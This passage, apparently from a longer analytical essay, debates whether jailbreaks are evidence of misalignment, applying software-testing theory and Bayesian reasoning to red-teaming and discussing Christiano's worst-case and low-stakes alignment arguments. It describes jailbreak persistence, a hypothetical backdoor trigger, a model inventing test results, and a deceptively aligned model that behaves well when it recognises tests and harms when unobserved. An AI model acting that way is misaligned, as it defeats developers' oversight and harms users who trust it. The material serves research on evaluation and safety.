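Another participant suggested searching only among plausible inputs, for instance those that a language model rates as reasonably probable. This would exclude strings of nonsense while keeping the strength of a search. A further suggestion was to look for scenarios that the model finds believable, and in which it reasons as it would in a real case and then behaves badly. A search of this kind would find bad behaviour in the model with the seafood recipes. It might also find it in many other models, since a persuasive lie is also a plausible input.

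What counts as a non-adversarial mix may also change. In the dispute over Garriga-Alonso's claims, the comment *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* observes that many of the most alarming failures need a "dirty" context, with odd goals or mixed signals that researchers added on purpose. It argues that such contexts may become common once people hand over large amounts of work to agents, which read web pages and one another's messages. If an agent encounters a garbled or manipulative text while doing honest work, its user hasn't jailbroken it, and Irving's average would have to include that case.

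### Four tests

The parties disagree partly about words, but their arguments depend on four questions that researchers can investigate.

The February post's argument depends on the model recognising the harm while it complies. The evidence from translated requests is mixed. In the study of 23 languages described earlier, the models' internal signal of harm was present in rare languages but often too weak to trigger a refusal. This could count as knowingly breaking a rule, which would support the post, or as confusion, which would support Garriga-Alonso. One further test would be to ask the model, in the same language but in a separate conversation, whether fulfilling the request would cause serious harm. If it reliably answered yes and still complied, the case that it recognises the harm would be much stronger.

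*Does the failure persist when the prompt is reworded?* A commenter on the post noted that rewording a carefully tuned jailbreak usually makes it much less effective, so the visible trick only partly explains why it works. A failure that depends on exact wording is weak evidence of what a model values. But Angell and colleagues' experiment with rewordings shows that a refusal can depend on exact wording too. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer was more than two million times as high in the worst rewording as in the original, though nobody had tuned the wording to defeat the model. Such a large change from plain rewording supports the post's claim that the model learned something narrower than the rule.

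*How much effort did it take?* One commenter had cited the Wolf theorem as proof that jailbreaking is always possible but, after rereading the paper, withdrew the claim that the probability can be raised arbitrarily high. Another replied that every secure system has adversarial inputs, since a correct password is one, and that security means making them hard to find. By this standard, Salmani and Lewis's test counts heavily against the models in it. The simulated user kept pursuing one request, with no optimisation, and on average about half of the answers were unsafe by the sixth reply. A stubborn person could do the same in a few minutes. An adversarial input that took enormous computation to find would be far weaker evidence, at least until somebody published it.

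*Is the harmful answer sustained?* This is the commenter's red zone, and Lu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen is a small example. After a jailbreak gave the model a criminal role, ordinary how-to questions restored its refusals in only half of the runs. So the bad state sometimes outlasted the attack, and recovery depended on a user changing the subject. An agent working alone writes much of its own input, and nobody may ask it an ordinary question.

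Whether a jailbreak shows misalignment depends on the jailbreak. A nonsense string that took days to compute, draws one bad sentence and fails when altered is weak evidence about a model's aims. The optimists would struggle to explain away a case in which a plain request works in most wordings, the model elsewhere identifies the request as harmful, and the model takes further harmful steps without prompting.

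### What would change each side's mind

Nearly everyone in the dispute has made a claim that some observation would count against.

| Position | Observation that should count against it |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks show inner misalignment | Models show little internal sign of recognising the harm when they comply |
| The assistant was deceived | The model still complies after learning that the story is false |
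| Another character answered | The model complies while its activations stay near the assistant end |
| A jailbreak is only misuse | Safety training fails in the same way when nobody wants a harmful result |
| Jailbreaks are passing confusion | Finding one gets no harder as models become more capable |

The February post also considers what would follow if developers finally stopped jailbreaks. Its author would count that as only weak evidence that alignment is easy, because success after years of trial and error differs from success at the start. That judgment requires a reasonable chance that patient patching would work even if alignment is hard. With the chances of continued jailbreaks used earlier, 60% on the pessimistic view and 10% on the optimistic one, an end to jailbreaks would be 90/40, or 2.25, times as likely on the optimistic view, which is fairly weak evidence. If the pessimistic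 view made continued jailbreaks 99% certain, their end would be 90 times as likely on the optimistic view. A new model that refused requests under disguises it had never met in training would be a quicker and more telling sign that alignment is easy.

Garriga-Alonso would track how much search it takes to find a jailbreak, using the same attack and budget on successive models. A falling success rate on a fixed set of old jailbreaks isn't enough, because developers may have trained on them, so GPT-6 Astra's better score on such a set is weak support. Running each jailbreak twice, once as written and once with reliable information that its story is false, could test the deception reply more directly. A model with sound values but poor judgement should refuse in the second case.

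One participant tried to settle part of the argument by experiment. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* asked 22 models from five developers how much they would want to be modified to have more or less of 173 traits, such as honesty or deceptiveness. If models were drawn to alignment whatever their training, models from different developers should have given similar answers. The correlation between how aligned a trait was and how much a model wanted more of it was 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.04 for Grok 4.1. The author moved from a middle position towards the pessimists.

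The result is weak evidence about behaviour. The author decided which traits counted as aligned, and scored obedience as aligned and independence as misaligned. GPT-4o opposed becoming more sycophantic, although critics have faulted it for sycophancy, so a model's answers about itself may only repeat what its training rewarded. The difference between developers is harder to dismiss. It suggests that how a model is trained matters a great deal even for something as easy as saying the right thing, as one would expect from both Hubinger's view and the February post.

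## Weighing the two kinds of evidence: a precedent and a worked example

Much of the dispute over jailbreaks is about how much a failure proves when someone had to search for it. Software engineers faced a similar question long before chat assistants. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two ways of testing a program. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in real use, and sees whether the program fails. In debug testing, the tester picks the inputs that seem most likely to make the program fail. For a language model, the operational profile is the deployment distribution, and adversarial search is a kind of debug testing.

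Only a small minority of industrial organisations used operational testing at the time. At the other extreme, the Cleanroom development method generally left out debug testing, and one critic said it led to false confidence.

### When each method wins

Frankl and colleagues ask which method leaves a program more reliable once developers have fixed every failure it found. In their model, a program has several failure regions, each a set of inputs that one fix corrects. Let $q_i$ be the chance that an input from real use falls in region $i$, and $d_i$ the chance that a debug test does. After $T$ tests, the expected failure rate in use is

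$$\text{debug: } \sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T, \qquad \text{operational: } \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T$$

Each term multiplies the failures that a region causes by the chance that all $T$ tests missed it.

If there is only one region, debug testing is better whenever $d > q$. This assumes both kinds of test cost the same. If instead a budget covers either $T_D$ debug tests or $T_R$ operational ones, and both chances are small, debug testing is better when $dT_D > qT_R$. For example, if a region causes one failure in 10,000 uses and one debug test in 100 would hit it, debug testing is still better when each debug test costs almost 100 times as much as an operational one.

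The comparison is less simple when there are several failure regions, because a debug tester may be good at finding the unimportant ones. Frankl and colleagues call the worst case the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures that hardly ever occur in use. Operational testing avoids this because it finds regions in proportion to how often they cause failures in use.

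In one of their examples, a program has a large region that causes a failure in 1 of 1,000 uses and 19 small ones that each cause a failure in 1 of 10,000. The debug tester divides the inputs into 20 groups, with one region in each, and tests every group equally. A test has a 5% chance of hitting the large region when it comes from the right group, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a small one.

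| Tests run | Failure rate after debug testing | Failure rate after operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290% | 0.290% |
| 400 | 0.226% | 0.250% |
| 1,318 | 0.193% | 0.193% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Debug testing quickly finds the large region and then almost nothing else. In more complicated cases, the better method can change twice during testing, which is a reason to use both. The tester can't tell when to switch, because the right time depends on regions not yet found.

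Another example shows that a high discovery rate can be misleading. A program fails in 1.5% of uses because of one big region (1%) and five small ones (0.1% each). To get the rate down to 1%, the developer must fix either the big region or all five small ones. With six tests, one aimed at each region, a debug tester has a 50% chance of finding each small region and a 1% chance of finding the big one. This tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for six operational tests. But the debug tester reaches the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the operational tester. On average, the debug tester leaves a slightly lower failure rate, 1.24% against 1.44%.

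When failures are extremely rare, random inputs will almost never trigger them, so debug testing offers the only hope of removing them. However, it can't demonstrate how reliable the program has become. Only operational testing can demonstrate that, and for extremely low failure rates it would take an infeasible number of tests.

### Where the analogy fails

The programs in the model always give the same result for the same input, so one correct result is enough to rule out failure on that input. One good answer from a language model isn't enough, because its answers to the same input can vary.

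Frankl and colleagues also assume that a fix removes the whole failure region and creates no new failures. They admit this is unrealistic even for ordinary software, and it is much less realistic for models. Training KataGo on some rings left it vulnerable to others. Retraining also changes weights that the model uses for every input, so a fix for one request can make the model refuse harmless ones.

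The model treats all failures as equally serious, although Frankl and colleagues suggest analysing each level of severity separately. That advice matters more for a chat assistant, whose failures range from an invented quotation to instructions for a weapon. The model also assumes that the tester notices every failure, whereas tests of language models rely heavily on automated judges that make mistakes.

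The operational profile is also harder to determine for a chat assistant. Even for ordinary software, *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) warns that it is difficult, if not impossible, to know the profile exactly before release, and that a testing plan suited to one profile can do badly under another. With a chat assistant, people who learn of a jailbreak also change the profile on purpose.

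Researchers have nonetheless applied the distinction to neural networks. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) adapts operational testing to them and lists the reasons people give for debug testing: software should be correct in all contexts, a precise operational profile may be unavailable, and highly reliable systems need testers to find rare bugs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) distinguishes methods built to find as many adversarial examples as possible from methods that assess reliability.

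### A worked example with assumed numbers

Suppose that a model has one of two failure rates. Under hypothesis A, it misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 ordinary conversations, and under hypothesis B, in 1 of a million. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them after we see some evidence $E$:

$$\frac{\Pr[A \mid E]}{\Pr[B \mid E]} = \frac{\Pr[A]}{\Pr[B]} \times \frac{\Pr[E \mid A]}{\Pr[E \mid B]}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. Kaur's calculations about clean results and attacks use the same ratio. The first two rows of the table follow from the two failure rates, but the chances for the searches are assumptions, chosen to be plausible.

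| Evidence | Chance under A | Chance under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 3,000 ordinary conversations | 0.22 | 4.5 in a billion | 50 million to 1 for A |
| No failure in 3,000 ordinary conversations | 0.05 | 0.997 | 20 to 1 for B |
| Success within 10,000 adaptive attempts | 0.999 | 0.95 | 1.05 to 1 for A |
| No success in 10,000 adaptive attempts | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 to 1 for B |
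| Success within 10 simple attempts | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 to 1 for A |
| No success in 10 simple attempts | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.9 to 1 for B |

If we start with A and B equally likely, three failures in ordinary conversations reduce the probability of B to about 1 in 50 million. An adversarial search that succeeds after 10,000 adaptive attempts raises the probability of A only from 50% to 51%, because we expected the search to succeed under either hypothesis. If the search fails after that many attempts, the probability of A drops to about 2%.

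Finding failures is the strongest evidence we can get from ordinary conversations, while finding none is the strongest we can get from a long search. But a long search would rarely find nothing. If we start from even odds, it has a 97% chance of finding a failure, and that result would barely change the odds.

If the two clean results are independent under each hypothesis, 3,000 clean conversations and a failed search together favour B by about 1,000 to 1. They might not be independent, because a model that recognises tests could pass both for the same reason.

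Comparing two rates is also a simplification, since the real rate could have any value. An estimate of zero after 3,000 clean conversations is too optimistic. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) points to Bayesian estimators for tests that find no failures. For example, with a prior that treats every rate as equally likely, the expected rate after those 3,000 conversations is 1 in 3,002.

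Some of these ratios are very sensitive to their assumptions. The 50 million to 1 ratio holds only if the judge is perfect. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 2,000, three flagged conversations favour A by only about 1.3 to 1, so someone should read all three. The 50 to 1 ratio for the failed search depends on guessed probabilities. If the chance that the search fails under A were 0.03 instead of 0.001, the ratio would fall to 1.7 to 1. A tester could replace the guesses with measurements by running the same search on older models whose failure rates in use are already known.

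### Short searches and readable failures

The last two rows of the table describe someone who tries ten ordinary wordings with no special method. Here a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a success would be surprising under B, while finding nothing in ten attempts means little.

A tester should record which attempt first succeeded. A search that allowed 10,000 attempts may have succeeded on the sixth, in which case the result belongs with those from short searches.

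A failure that people can describe in words is more useful than the search result alone, because a tester can look for its trigger in ordinary conversations. Suppose a search of 10,000 attempts finds that the model invents test results half the time when a user asks it to recheck finished work. If such requests appear in 1 of 500 ordinary conversations, this failure alone produces a rate of 1 in 1,000, and A is right. If they appear in 1 of 500,000, the failure contributes only 1 in a million, which fits B but doesn't establish it, because other triggers could add to the rate.

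*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) proposes a search that favours failures likely to occur in use. Nobody can estimate the probability of every input, so the paper uses a rough probability for each "cell" of similar inputs and a measure of how natural an input is within its cell. A description in words, such as "a closed ring of stones", defines a much larger cell.

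### Which question the evidence has to answer

The hypotheses so far concern ordinary conversations, and a developer who wants to estimate harm to ordinary users should give most weight to samples of those conversations. OpenAI's comparison supports this, though it included only 13 cases. Replayed conversations predicted the direction of large changes in 92% of cases, while hard prompts did so in 54%. Adversarial search matters here mainly for harms that are too rare to sample and too serious to ignore.

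Hostile users choose their inputs, so a low average failure rate does little to stop them. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris separates situations in which something is optimising against you from those in which a random process happens to produce bad results. An opponent will look for the bad possibilities even if they are rare, whereas with a random process the risk depends on how common they are.

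The successful search that barely affected the odds between A and B is now the main result, because anyone with the same budget can probably do the same. If the testers work much as real attackers do, their search is in effect operational testing, with the attackers' attempts as the operational profile. If 200 attackers each give up after 50 attempts, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, we should expect about one success. Once that attacker posts the input online, all 200 can succeed if it works reliably. It therefore matters how much effort the first success takes and how quickly the developer can block a published attack, and 3,000 ordinary conversations measure neither.

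A third possibility is that the model itself chooses when to do harm. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the concern that a model could learn what training rewards and then appear aligned so that training doesn't change it. Such a model might behave well in tests and ordinary use, and do harm only when it judges that the harm would succeed. In 3,000 ordinary conversations with no such opportunity, it would look exactly like a harmless model, so a clean sample would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

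A search does better only if it can stage a convincing opportunity. A harmless model never takes one, so a success would be extremely strong evidence that the model is not harmless. But if there is a 99% chance that the other model recognises the whole batch of staged opportunities as a test and behaves, finding nothing favours the harmless model by only 1.01 to 1. Longer searches don't help unless they make the staging more convincing or look inside the model.

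Redwood Research judges that models at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so weaknesses in current alignment tests aren't yet critical. But Redwood is unsure whether those tests alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later. Shlegeris argues that training isn't aimed at producing a model that deceives its developers, so the chance of getting one depends on how common such models are among those that training could produce. Worst-case thinking applies to what such a model would do if developers did get one.

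### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that good average performance isn't enough for powerful AI. A powerful system that fails could quickly do irreversible damage, so developers need to ensure that it never fails too badly, even on rare occasions or on new kinds of input.

He wants to exclude malign failures, in which the system keeps acting competently but pursues an unintended goal. In what he calls a benign failure, the system meets something unfamiliar and performs badly, perhaps in a way that serves an attacker. He thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to rule these out in the worst case. KataGo's mistakes about rings would be benign, as would most jailbreaks.

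Searching for failures and training on them can't provide such a guarantee alone. Christiano imagines that it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure. A year is about $2^{25}$ seconds, so a tester who searches for a year finds about 25 failures. A million copies of the model running for a year would encounter about 45, including about 20 that the tester never found.

His remedy is to make the search easier than real life, for instance by letting the searcher use or alter the model's internal computation. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on his work, describes a model with a hidden rule to kill everyone if it sees the solution to a certain logic problem. If the problem is too hard to solve, no search can produce the triggering input. But a searcher who only has to supply a "pseudo-input", such as a description of the input, could still expose the rule.

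One reply is that a guarantee of this kind is not achievable. Testers would have to find every serious kind of failure or prove that none exists, and a proof needs a precise definition of catastrophe, which nobody has written. Tools for looking inside a model can reveal some dangers without showing that there are no others.

A more constructive reply draws on Christiano's own later work. In *low stakes alignment*, he describes a setting in which average behaviour is enough, because a few decisions can't matter much and developers can collect new data and retrain before the harm adds up. When the mix of inputs changes, the model may do badly for a while, but the total harm done while it adapts is small. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction and reserves the search for worst-case failures to settings where a catastrophe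 is possible.

Christiano puts a rough limit on the total loss, compared with an aligned model, of

$$O(\rho\, k \sqrt{T})$$

where $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, $k$ is the number of decisions the model makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. Ignoring constants, if $\rho$ is 1 and $k$ is 100, the limit is 0.1 per decision over a million decisions and 0.01 over a hundred million. The standard proof covers simpler kinds of model than neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. If one decision could cost a million, the limit would be too high to be of any use.

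The reply is then to keep $\rho$ and $k$ small, for example by limiting what a model can do without approval, and to learn from its mistakes. One reader of the post later declared the low-stakes problem mostly solved. Even if that is right, two doubts remain. First, Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in a thousand small steps that people don't understand, even if no single step is dangerous. Second, the lessons so far come from models that people can still check. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike calls aligning such models doing alignment "on easy mode", and Hubinger agrees that overseeing systems smarter than humans is the crucial problem.

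The reply is convincing for a chat assistant that answers everyday questions, where most mistakes are small and developers soon hear of them. It is weaker for agents, because giving them more authority raises $\rho$, and $k$ includes the time it takes people to recognise a problem. The evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face went ahead even though a team at OpenAI had seen a warning sign weeks earlier. If a model behaves well until it has a chance to cause harm, $k$ has no limit, because developers would have no bad behaviour to retrain on until the harm was done.
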